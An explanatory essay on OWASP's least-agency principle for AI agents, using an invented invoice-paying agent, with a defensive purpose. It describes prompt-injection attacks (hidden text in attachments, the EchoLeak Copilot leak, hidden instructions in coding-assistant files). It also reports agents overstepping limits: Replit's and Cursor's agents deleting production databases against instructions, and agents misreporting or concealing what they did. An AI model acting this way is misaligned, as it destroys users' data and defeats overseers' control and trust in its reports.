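# The principle of least agency for autonomous AI applications

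## What OWASP's principle of least agency says

Least agency is a security principle for software built on AI agents. An organisation that follows it gives an agent only as much freedom to act and decide as the agent's task requires, and doesn't use agents for tasks that can be done without one. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, promoted the principle in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks published in December 2025 and dated 2026. The name echoes least privilege, the much older rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires.

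Agency here means the tools, permissions and autonomy that an organisation gives an agent. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without a person's approval. Some writers use "agency" more narrowly, and several published accounts of OWASP's principle cover only autonomy.

### Agents and the text they read

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function that the model can call to read from or act on another system, for instance to query a database or send mail. The model only produces text, so the surrounding program runs the tools. The program sends the model the goal, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a finished answer or a request for a tool, including the values to use, such as an address or an amount. The program runs the tool,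 adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the model gives a finished answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OWASP's guide to agentic threats and mitigations describes refinements of this loop, such as splitting a goal into smaller tasks and having the model evaluate its earlier actions before it plans the next ones. Because nobody writes out the sequence of steps beforehand, an agent is useful for irregular work, but its behaviour is hard to predict.

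The example throughout is an invented company that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. It sets up an agent that reads the suppliers' mail, matches each invoice to an order and pays it. The agent has four tools, which read the mailbox, search the company's orders, send mail to suppliers and make payments. Suppose an invoice for €1,840 arrives for printer parts. The model uses the mailbox tool to get the text of the message and its attachment, and picks out the order number and the amount. It calls the order tool with that number, gets back an order for the same parts at the same price, and calls the payment tool. If the price had differed, the model might have written to the supplier to ask why, or it might have paid anyway. The company has left that choice to the model unless it has built in a rule for such cases.

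*Parallax* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, distinguishes agents, which produce actions, from conversational models, which produce content. A chatbot's wrong answer about an invoice does no harm until somebody acts on it, but when an agent makes a wrong payment, the money has already gone by the time anybody in the company reads about it.

The agent can also be attacked, because outsiders can write to it. The supplier's mail and the company's own instructions both reach the model as words in its input, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model takes text in a mail, web page or file as an instruction, although its user never gave it. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by one of the leaders of the OWASP list, explains that agents interpret text as intent, so a small planted instruction can overturn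 a whole plan. An attacker could put white text on the white background of an attachment, telling the invoice agent to mail last month's invoices to an outside address before paying. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks describes much the same scenario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, where attackers trick an invoice-processing agent into mailing out sensitive documents.

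Researchers have shown that such attacks work on commercial products. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI*, Drew's guide for developers, recounts the EchoLeak case. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a crafted email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to send confidential emails, files and chat logs to an attacker without any action by the user. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale and had patched it by May 2025. Sotiropoulos points out that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or break an access rule, because the assistant could already read the data and send it out.

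### The list and its current edition

OWASP is an online community, led by a non-profit foundation, that publishes free guidance on software security. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that OWASP's Top 10 lists have become a common baseline in companies' security programmes. The agentic list sets out ten classes of risk, with examples and mitigations for each, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with helping to develop it. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain that the project had already written about excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and that they wanted to go deeper. The post does not mention least agency. The list classifies risks but does not measure them. *The Agent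 Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, likewise assigns at least one of the ten entries to each of the 451 incidents within the list's scope, and warns against reading the result as a severity score or an estimate of real-world risk.

In early December 2026, OWASP's download page still offered the first edition, dated 9 December 2025. OWASP had issued a 2026 version of its sister list, on language-model applications in general, that August, but the 2025 text on least agency remains its current position.

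### The wording of the principle

OWASP presents least agency before the ten risks, as one of two design principles for the whole list, according to HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). The other is strong observability. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, written by a member of the list's review board, reports that OWASP also recommends least agency as a mitigation for the second risk, tool misuse, in which an agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. OWASP recommends it there alongside least privilege for tools, approval of individual actions, sandboxes (closed environments in which code can run without reaching other systems) and controls on outgoing data. The reviewer says the concept will be new to many readers. He also reports related measures under other names for other risks: least privilege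 for agents and tools to keep attackers from hijacking an agent's goals, and permissions limited to one task and a set time to keep them from abusing its identity.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* both say that agents should receive only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Neither marks the phrase as a quotation, so OWASP's exact wording is uncertain. The identical wording suggests a common source, which may well be OWASP's text, but one outlet could also have taken the phrase from the other, so it is safer to treat it as a paraphrase.

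Other accounts word the principle differently, in ways that matter in practice. HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic on websites, says agents should have no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. "Justifies" is looser than "required", which would have the company in the example remove every freedom the invoice agent could manage without. Under HUMAN Security's wording, the company may leave the agent some extra freedom because the time saved seems worth the risk. *Parallax* offers a third version, in which autonomy "should be earned and bounded, not granted by default". A year of correct payments would then be a reason to let the agent pay larger sums, whereas under the other two wordings that record alone would not be enough, since the task is still the same.

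The reading that ties agency to the task has wider support, with versions of it in TechRepublic, Aikido, HUMAN Security and the *Least Agency* glossary entry in Non-Human & AI Identity Journal. But the idea of earned autonomy also has some basis in OWASP's list. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how systems should authorise agents' actions, includes the adaptive adjustment of autonomy and human oversight among OWASP's recommended mitigations. An organisation could reconcile the two readings by using the task to set an agent's maximum agency and its record to determine how much of that it currently has, though none of these sources attributes that approach to OWASP.

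### Two instructions in one

Least agency contains two instructions, which short summaries tend to merge or reduce to one. The first is to use no agent where the task does not need one. The second is to give any agent in use no more agency than its task needs. The phrase about minimum autonomy covers only the second, because it presupposes an agent.

The best source for the first instruction is Drew, who describes OWASP's principle as a call to avoid agentic behaviour where it is unnecessary, because unneeded autonomy enlarges the attack surface (the set of points at which an attacker can get at a system) without adding value. Drew's account comes from a developer's blog that isn't close to OWASP, so the attribution is less well supported than that of the second instruction. The reasoning still holds up well enough on its own, since an attacker can't hijack an agent that was never built.

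The two instructions can lead to very different designs in the invoice example. If an invoice arrives in a standard electronic format, with an order number and an amount equal to the amount on the order, an ordinary script can look up the order, compare the two figures and release the payment. The script only compares fields, so a sentence hidden in the attachment has no effect on it. Under the first instruction, the company would send all such invoices to the script rather than the agent. A language model is useful for less regular invoices, such as one that bills for part of a delivery and explains the shortfall in a paragraph of prose. Under the second instruction, the agent may need to read the mail and the order, but it isn't clear that it also needs to make the payment, since it could propose a match and leave the payment to a clerk.

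A team that knows only the second instruction will start with an agent that handles all 1,000 invoices and then restrict what the agent can do. The team may end up with a carefully restricted agent doing work that a script could have done without exposure to prompt injection.

The second instruction also places some of the fault with the people who set up the agent, which many people would overlook. *Parallax* cites Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, as observing that an agent can work as designed and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries were unclear, its permissions too broad or its use of tools loosely governed. On this view, when the invoice agent mails out last month's invoices, whoever allowed a bill-paying agent to send any document to any address is partly at fault. A better model might resist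 the planted sentence more often, but a mail tool that can send only to addresses already in the supplier register would stop that particular leak whatever the model did.

OWASP addresses the people who build agents. HUMAN Security extends the principle to organisations whose websites other people's agents visit, and proposes that they allow each agent only the narrowest set of actions that is of value to them and their users. For example, an agent that compares prices doesn't need to log in and edit account details. Similarly, a supplier with a web portal could let the invoice agent download bills but not change the account. An agent can therefore have less freedom than its owner intended. This extension is HUMAN Security's own, and the company sells products for the purpose.

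### Why observability comes with it

HUMAN Security explains OWASP's strong observability as the ability to follow what an agent does and why, including which tools it calls and under which identity. It argues that organisations should both limit and watch their agents, because limits alone reduce risk without showing where agents still do harm, and watching alone does not stop them from overreaching. Drew adds that without thorough logs, minor faults quickly spread unnoticed and become system-wide failures. In his slides, Sotiropoulos tells organisations not to give agents broad privileges or open-ended tools, and not to run them without telemetry, the automatic recording of what a system does.

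The company needs a record that links every tool call to the invoice that prompted it, because access controls can miss the kind of misuse that least agency is meant to contain. If the invoice agent sends documents to a stranger using a mail tool it is permitted to use, it breaks no access rule and triggers no alarm. Somebody can detect the misuse only by comparing the action with the task and noticing that a routine, fully matched invoice gave no reason to write to anybody. At 1,000 invoices a month, or nearly 50 each working day, no clerk will make that comparison from memory.

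This record has to come from the program that runs the tools, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Pillar Security, a firm that studies attacks on AI systems, used invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants. SC Media reports that the assistants followed the instructions, inserted an outside script into the code, and did not mention the change in their replies to the user. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which a software-writing agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and then produced misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. In another scenario he gives, similar to the invoice example, an assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. An attacker has corrupted the stored information behind that check, and the employee approves a fraudulent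 payment. A log of tool calls reliably shows what an agent did, but the "why" in observability is harder to establish, because the agent's stated reasons are more text from the same model.

### What OWASP leaves open

Critics of the list have mostly complained that it is hard to apply. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits OWASP with turning scattered research into categories that security teams can test, but says the list is difficult to turn into working controls, covers little of a system's life cycle, and gives too little detail on how attacks appear. An unsigned overview, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, criticizes OWASP for introducing least agency without guidance on how to implement it.

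OWASP recommends many specific controls under the individual entries, and some of them clearly limit agency. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* retells one of OWASP's examples, in which a purchasing agent obtains authorisation for a purchase. The user's spending limit then falls, but the agent completes the purchase with the earlier authorisation. OWASP's remedy, which a developer could build, is to authorise each action afresh and to grant permissions for one task and a limited time.

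In this example, however, OWASP's remedy only keeps the agent within its current spending limit and does not help anyone decide how high that limit should be. In their accounts of the OWASP list, neither Resilient Cyber nor HUMAN Security reports a unit for measuring agency, a test for whether an agent has too much, or a procedure for finding the least that a task needs. The Non-Human & AI Identity Journal observes that no single standard governs least agency and that usage is still evolving, with some teams applying the term only to permissions to execute actions. Two careful engineers could therefore both try to follow the principle, and one might let the invoice agent pay up to €500 without a person's approval while the other allowed €5,000.

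## Why limiting an agent's permissions is not enough

Both engineers would probably begin by limiting the agent's permissions. Programmers have spent fifty years learning to restrict what programs can do, and these restrictions prevent a great deal of harm. But an agent can still misuse the permissions its task requires, so least agency has to involve more than careful permissions.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

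Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They listed it among eight design principles for secure systems, mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that when fewer programs hold a privilege, auditors have fewer to examine after it is misused. Under this principle, the company in the example would not give its invoice agent a mail account that can delete messages or a database login that can change order prices.

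Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires a system to check every access to every object. Least privilege depends on it, because a narrow permission can't protect data if another route to it skips the check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime, as happened with OWASP's purchasing agent.

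Few organisations get close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. The excess persists because the holders never use most of it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds that nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for each new task, so companies settled for assigning permissions by job role. The paper argues that because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, a system could work out the agent's permissions each time it assigns work.

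### The confused deputy

A program can do harm using permissions it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

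Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Narrowing Tymshare's licence to the one file in SYSX that the compiler needed to write, the statistics file, would not have fully solved the problem, because Hardy points out that this file needs protection too. A user could still have named it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have wiped the statistics using a permission it needed.

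Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for one of the user's own files, and the compiler uses it to write to that file. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct output there.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy attack for agents. Let R be the set of (party, resource) pairs for which the system permits access. The attack occurs when an agent, at a user's request, accesses a target for which (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks to see everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, looks them up. A system can prevent this by checking the user's rights as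 well as the agent's.

Neither remedy offers much protection against a forged invoice. No supplier, honest or not, has the right to move money out of the company's account, so the sender could never supply a ticket for the payment. Paying any invoice means using the company's authority at an outsider's suggestion. The payment would also pass the formal check, because the accounts department set the agent to work and both are allowed to pay suppliers.

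### From permissions to decisions

The argument for limiting more than permissions runs as follows:

Premise 1: An agent's permissions determine which actions it can take.

Premise 2: The agent chooses among those actions while it runs, on the basis of text that may be wrong or hostile.

Premise 3: Some harmful actions use only permissions that the task requires.

Conclusion: Some harm can be reduced only by limiting the agent's choice.

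Permissions determine what an agent can do only if the system checks every action, which is harder with agents than with ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps, which reach protected services through an interface where the phone can check each request. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes instead, and a rule about clicks treats a click that opens a page the same as one that pays a bill. An agent can also have more reach than its list of permissions suggests. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that has no access to some sensitive data but can approve access for somebody else. These problems justify checking actions at a better point and reviewing permissions more thoroughly, but they don't change the argument, because they only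 make the set of possible actions larger than it looks.

Where permission checks do work, they provide a certainty that limits on a model's choices cannot. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its system, however sophisticated its reasoning. If the company never gives the invoice agent a way to change supplier records, a hidden instruction cannot make it change one.

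The premise about choice is the most secure of the three. The developer of an ordinary app decides what the app does, so a reviewer can read the code and judge which permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed code. A user might ask it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and then to summarize the same issue. The comment requires permission to write in one box and the summary doesn't, but nobody knows whether the agent needs that permission until the user types the request. The script that pays regular invoices also makes choices while it runs, but only between outcomes that a programmer wrote down beforehand.

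Better models would reduce the danger from hostile text but not remove it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. They also explain why a model can't simply ignore instructions it finds in documents. An agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's description, and one that is summarising an issue may sensibly follow a reference to a second issue. Similarly, if a supplier writes that an invoice replaces the one sent on Monday, the agent should act on that information, but a fraudster could make the same claim falsely.

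An agent can also cause harm without reading hostile text. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes "harmful misoperation", in which an agent turns a vague or partly observed goal into irreversible steps that its user never intended. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the incidents below fit this description. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that agents often choose a highly privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. It attributes this to systems that check privilege only when a tool runs, which gives agents no reason to consider it while planning.

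Human clerks also make decisions based on unreliable text, and forged invoices fool some of them. But companies don't rely on permissions alone for clerks either. They commonly require a second signature for payments above a certain amount, which limits how much one person may decide.

Most of the dispute is about whether harmful actions use only the permissions that a task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent program that books a trip to Paris. An attacker has tampered with the flight search tool so that its results include an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. The agent needs to make payments to book a trip, but it doesn't need to pay strangers, so a permission that covered only known airlines and hotels would have stopped the fraud.

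Permissions can be much more specific than "may make payments". According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), least privilege for agents has to cover which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the selected tool, what values the agent passes to it, how much data it returns, and how much authority the agent delegates to other agents. The company in the example could therefore permit a payment only if the supplier is in its register, the bank account is the one on file, the order is still open and the amount does not exceed the order's. Most forged invoices would then fail. If a forger copied a real supplier's details, the payment would still go to that supplier.

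A rule that caps payments at the order's total would still let some harmful payments through. Suppose a registered supplier delivers 60 of the 100 cartridges on an order and sends an invoice for 90, with a paragraph explaining the shortfall. The rule has to permit this amount because valid invoices for part deliveries could be for any amount up to the total. The company could add checks against its delivery records and returned goods, but each check moves part of the decision from the model into a rule and may block some valid invoices. A permission that allowed every correct payment and no others would have to contain the whole procedure for deciding which payments are correct, and the company could run that procedure as a script. So for any task that needs an agent, the permissions have to allow some wrong actions.

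A system might instead derive a narrow permission from the wording of each task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a wider permission than the user intended. Hostile text would then affect what the agent can do as well as what it chooses to do.

The conclusion that some harm can be reduced "only" by limiting choice is slightly too strong. The company could also delay payments so that a clerk can cancel them, or insure itself against fraud. It could remove the payment permission, but the agent could then no longer do that part of the task. The premises support the weaker conclusion that, once permissions are as narrow as the task allows, the company can prevent further harm from the agent only by limiting its choices or making their results easier to undo.

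### Whether least agency is only least privilege done properly

A defender of least privilege can accept all of this and still argue that no new principle is needed. "May pay if a clerk approves" is itself a permission with a condition attached. On this view, a company that lets its agent pay any amount unsupervised has granted more privilege than the job needs, which already violates least privilege.

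History supports this objection. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed. They also preferred a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, a principle they called separation of privilege. A payment that requires both an agent's request and a clerk's approval follows this principle. Zhang and colleagues think the 1975 principles, together with a few later ones such as layered defences, are what agents need.

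The meaning of least privilege has also widened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it for agents as keeping their capabilities to the minimum needed for the current task and context, and includes limits on how often they act and points at which they must obtain fresh authorisation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes work that considers the model's uncertainty when granting permission, and proposes that an agent's authority should also depend on whether the evidence for its safety still applies. If permissions can depend on the task, the time, the model's confidence and a person's consent, they can impose most of the limits on autonomy that anyone would want.

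The best way to show that permissions are not enough is to find limits that can't be written as rights over a resource. Limits on the order and number of an agent's steps are weak candidates, because they can be written as access rules. A system can withhold the payment tool until the agent has looked up the order, and it can refuse more than ten payments an hour. Both rules need a checker that remembers earlier actions, but they still control access. Such rules are hard to maintain, as Hardy found in a much simpler system at Tymshare, where the condition for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Every new exception made some previously secure program insecure, and every new restriction broke a legitimate program.

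An agent's choice of goal is harder to express as a permission. A request to email a supplier could serve the goal of resolving a price difference or a goal planted by an attacker, and the checker receives the same request either way. The company can label each permission with a task, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular request serves that task.

Limiting permissions also doesn't ensure that an agent stops when it should. A limit on the number of steps may stop it only long after that point. If an invoice matches no order, for example, the agent should leave it alone and ask a clerk. Access control can block what the agent requests, but it can't make the agent ask a question. The company can require the agent to ask before it pays, but this won't catch an agent that ignores an invoice because it wrongly concludes the invoice is a duplicate, since that agent never requests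 a payment.

Least privilege and least agency differ most clearly on whether to use an agent at all. The script for regular invoices and the agent could have identical permissions to read mail, look up orders and pay suppliers. Least privilege would then treat them alike, although only the agent is open to prompt injection. A defender of least privilege could still cite economy of mechanism, another of the 1975 principles, under which a design should be as simple and small as possible. That would favour the script, but it is a different principle from least privilege.

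The objection mostly holds for enforcement. Approval points, spending limits, fixed sequences and time limits are conditional permissions, and engineers can build them with access control methods. The objection does not hold for selecting goals, judging when to stop and ask, or deciding to use an agent, which are design matters a company has to settle before anyone writes an access rule. The separate name also has some practical value, because a company that reviews privileges by job role could approve the invoice agent's permissions without asking which decisions the model makes.

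### Replit's agent and the production database

Two well-documented incidents test the argument. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, after nine days of work the agent deleted the live production database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

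The agent later attributed the deletion to panic after some database queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he did restore it.

A narrower permission would have prevented the loss. The agent needed to change tables while building the application but not to delete live records, so it should have had a credential for a development database only. No such credential was possible at the time because the application used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr says it had not realised. Replit had to separate the two before a permission could keep the agent out of the live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit's documentation now describes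 a separate production database for each published app.

Narrower autonomy would also have prevented the loss. During the freeze, the agent could have run in a mode that let it discuss plans without changing anything, or the program running its tools could have held every destructive command until Lemkin approved it. Lemkin could only try to impose such limits by writing to the agent, and the model received his warnings as more text, which it could act against. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze, and doubts that the planning mode Replit then promised would fully enforce one.

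A defender of least privilege could reasonably cite this incident. A freeze temporarily withdraws permission to write, and enforcing one in a database requires no theory of agency.

### Cursor's agent and PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

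To do so, the agent searched for a token, a secret string that authorizes a program to give commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other command, including deletion. Railway's programming interface immediately deleted the volume and its backups without requiring confirmation. The whole incident took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its written rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

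Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main events but not on permissions. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. These limits control where a token works. Apart from a separate scheme for outside applications, Abdelwahab describes no way to let a token manage domains but not delete volumes. If Crane needed the token for domains in production, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the database there. A token limited to domain operations would certainly have prevented the loss.

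The incident also shows that an agent can misuse a credential it wasn't given if it can find that credential itself. PocketOS never gave the agent this token for its task, but left it where the agent could read it. A sandbox containing only the files for the staging task would have kept the token out of reach.

Narrowing the agent's autonomy by requiring approval for every deletion would have saved the database, provided the agent couldn't bypass the check. The agent deleted the volume with a general-purpose command for sending web requests, so a check inside Cursor that looked only for known deletion tools might have missed it. A check in Railway's interface would have caught the request whatever program sent it, as complete mediation requires. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," and asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a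 text message to a person.

A second limit, requiring the agent to stop and report the mismatched credential instead of repairing it, would have applied earlier. A perfectly narrow token would have prevented the agent from deleting the production volume, but the agent would still have been looking for something to delete or change in staging.

PocketOS got its data back, according to both Abdelwahab and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway has since changed its interface so that anyone can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as users of its website already could. This delay would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience without limiting the agent's permissions or choices.

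The Replit and PocketOS agents both had more permission than their tasks needed, so those losses are better evidence for applying least privilege properly than for going beyond it. EchoLeak is closer to a case of harm done with only the required permissions, because an office assistant has to read its user's mail to answer questions about it. However, the assistant had less need of a way to send the contents to strangers.

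The PocketOS case does show, however, why excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent is involved. Abdelwahab notes that automated deployment scripts have long relied on the same interface, which runs any command that comes with a valid token. When a script's credential doesn't work, the script normally stops, because nobody has programmed it to search other files for a better one. The agent did search, found a token, and used a power that Crane didn't know the token had. Judging by the figures for cloud accounts and GitHub workflows, most companies can't find and remove every excess permission, so they have a reason to limit what an agent may do when it meets an obstacle.

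## What there is to limit: tools, permissions and freedom to decide

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its 2025 Top 10 for language-model applications, divides what a company can limit in an agent into three parts. OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, whatever caused the model to go wrong. The definition therefore covers ordinary mistakes by the model as well as manipulation by an attacker.

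### The three causes of excessive agency

OWASP lists three root causes, and a system can have more than one of them:

- Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do things its task doesn't require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents might install a ready-made tool that also modifies and deletes them, or might forget to remove a tool that the team tried out and dropped.
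- Excessive permissions means that a tool has more rights on another system than the task requires. A tool for reading a database might log in with an account that can also change and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that the application takes high-impact actions without independent verification or approval. It might delete a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse because both determine what an agent can do. Functionality depends on the tool's code, and permissions depend on the account the tool uses. A tool might have a single function that looks up orders, while its account can also delete them. The model can't delete orders through that function, but a bug in the tool, or a second tool that uses the same account, could make it possible.

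The loss at PocketOS involved all three causes: an open-ended tool for sending web requests, a token valid for every operation, and a deletion that needed no confirmation. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible. For example, if an application needs to write to a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than one that can run any command.

OWASP illustrates the causes with an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. The assistant needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. An attacker emails the person, and the model follows instructions in the message to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP proposes a remedy for each cause. The developer could use a tool that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or require the person to review every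 draft and press "send".

OWASP says the developer can use these remedies singly or together, but they aren't equally good for this task. An assistant that only summarises mail has no reason to send any, so the developer should remove that ability, ideally both from the tool and at the mail service. The service will then block sending even if the agent finds another route to it. Requiring the person to press "send" keeps the ability and relies on the person to read each draft carefully. That remedy suits an assistant whose job includes writing mail, such as the invoice agent, which may have to ask a supplier about a price. OWASP adds that limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

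None of these measures protects the summary. The same hostile message could get the model to leave out a warning from the bank or describe a fraudulent request as urgent, since both require only read access.

### The 2026 revision

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, the new entry gives the same three causes. Respan reports that OWASP advises developers to keep credentials and the ability to change data in trusted code. OWASP also advises them to pass privileged requests through a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules and rechecks each request's intent and values when the request runs. Respan adds that OWASP now separates its two lists more firmly. The language-model list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model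 that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems.

OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote received three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split because one noisy year of data could otherwise override practitioners' collective judgement. The incident data can still move an entry by a tier where it differs widely from the vote.

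OWASP's (2026) release about the edition does not attribute the rise of Excessive Agency to either the vote or the incidents, but it quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, a supporter of the project, who says this is the risk on which "expert judgment and the record agree most clearly". Respan says the project attributes the rise to that agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to the practitioners.

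These accounts are compatible. If the vote and the incidents both placed the risk near the top, the vote would probably have raised it on its own, and the incidents confirmed the result. The rise therefore mostly reflects practitioners' concerns, with some support from recorded harm. The incident record has its own bias because it contains only publicly reported incidents. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which the project leaders attribute to how hard security teams work to stop it.

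Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because a system can find and close its own security gaps only with enough agency. This is a good argument against giving an agent less agency than its task needs. But it doesn't show that OWASP is wrong about excessive agency, because an agent that must repair itself needs more agency than one that only pays invoices. His argument is harder to answer when nobody can predict which repairs the system will need, because then nobody can say how much agency would be excessive.

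### The parts of autonomy

OWASP's one example of excessive autonomy is a missing confirmation. But an agent that asks before every payment may still decide what to work on, run all night and act on notes it made last month. Autonomy has at least seven parts, which a company can grant or withhold separately:

- Choice of goal is the freedom to decide which outcome to pursue, including whether to start work that nobody requested.
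- Choice of plan is the freedom to decide which tools to call, in what order, and when the task is finished.
- Choice of parameters is the freedom to decide which values to give a tool, such as an amount or a recipient.
- Length of run is how much the agent can do, in actions, time or money, before a person reviews its work.
- Memory is what the agent can save during one task and use in another.
- Delegation is the freedom to give work to other agents and to decide what those agents may use.
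- Acquisition is the freedom to add tools or credentials to those the company provided.

Goals and plans overlap, because a step in one plan can be the goal of a smaller one. The PocketOS agent's decision to fix the mismatched credential could be seen as a step towards finishing its task or as a new goal. In practice, an agent has chosen a goal if the outcome it pursues isn't in the task that a person set. A person who sets a vague task leaves this choice to the agent by accident. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, warns against asking an agent to "improve the user experience" and prefers a specific target, such as making a page usable within one second.

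Osmani recommends writing a contract before each run. It sets out the goal, what the goal excludes, the scope, the tools and permissions, and a measurable stopping condition. It also specifies what evidence will show that the work is done, who gets involved and when, and how much time and money the agent may use. He suggests tracking run length by measuring the average number of actions per human instruction. If a clerk reviews the invoice agent's work once a week, the agent processes about 230 invoices between reviews.

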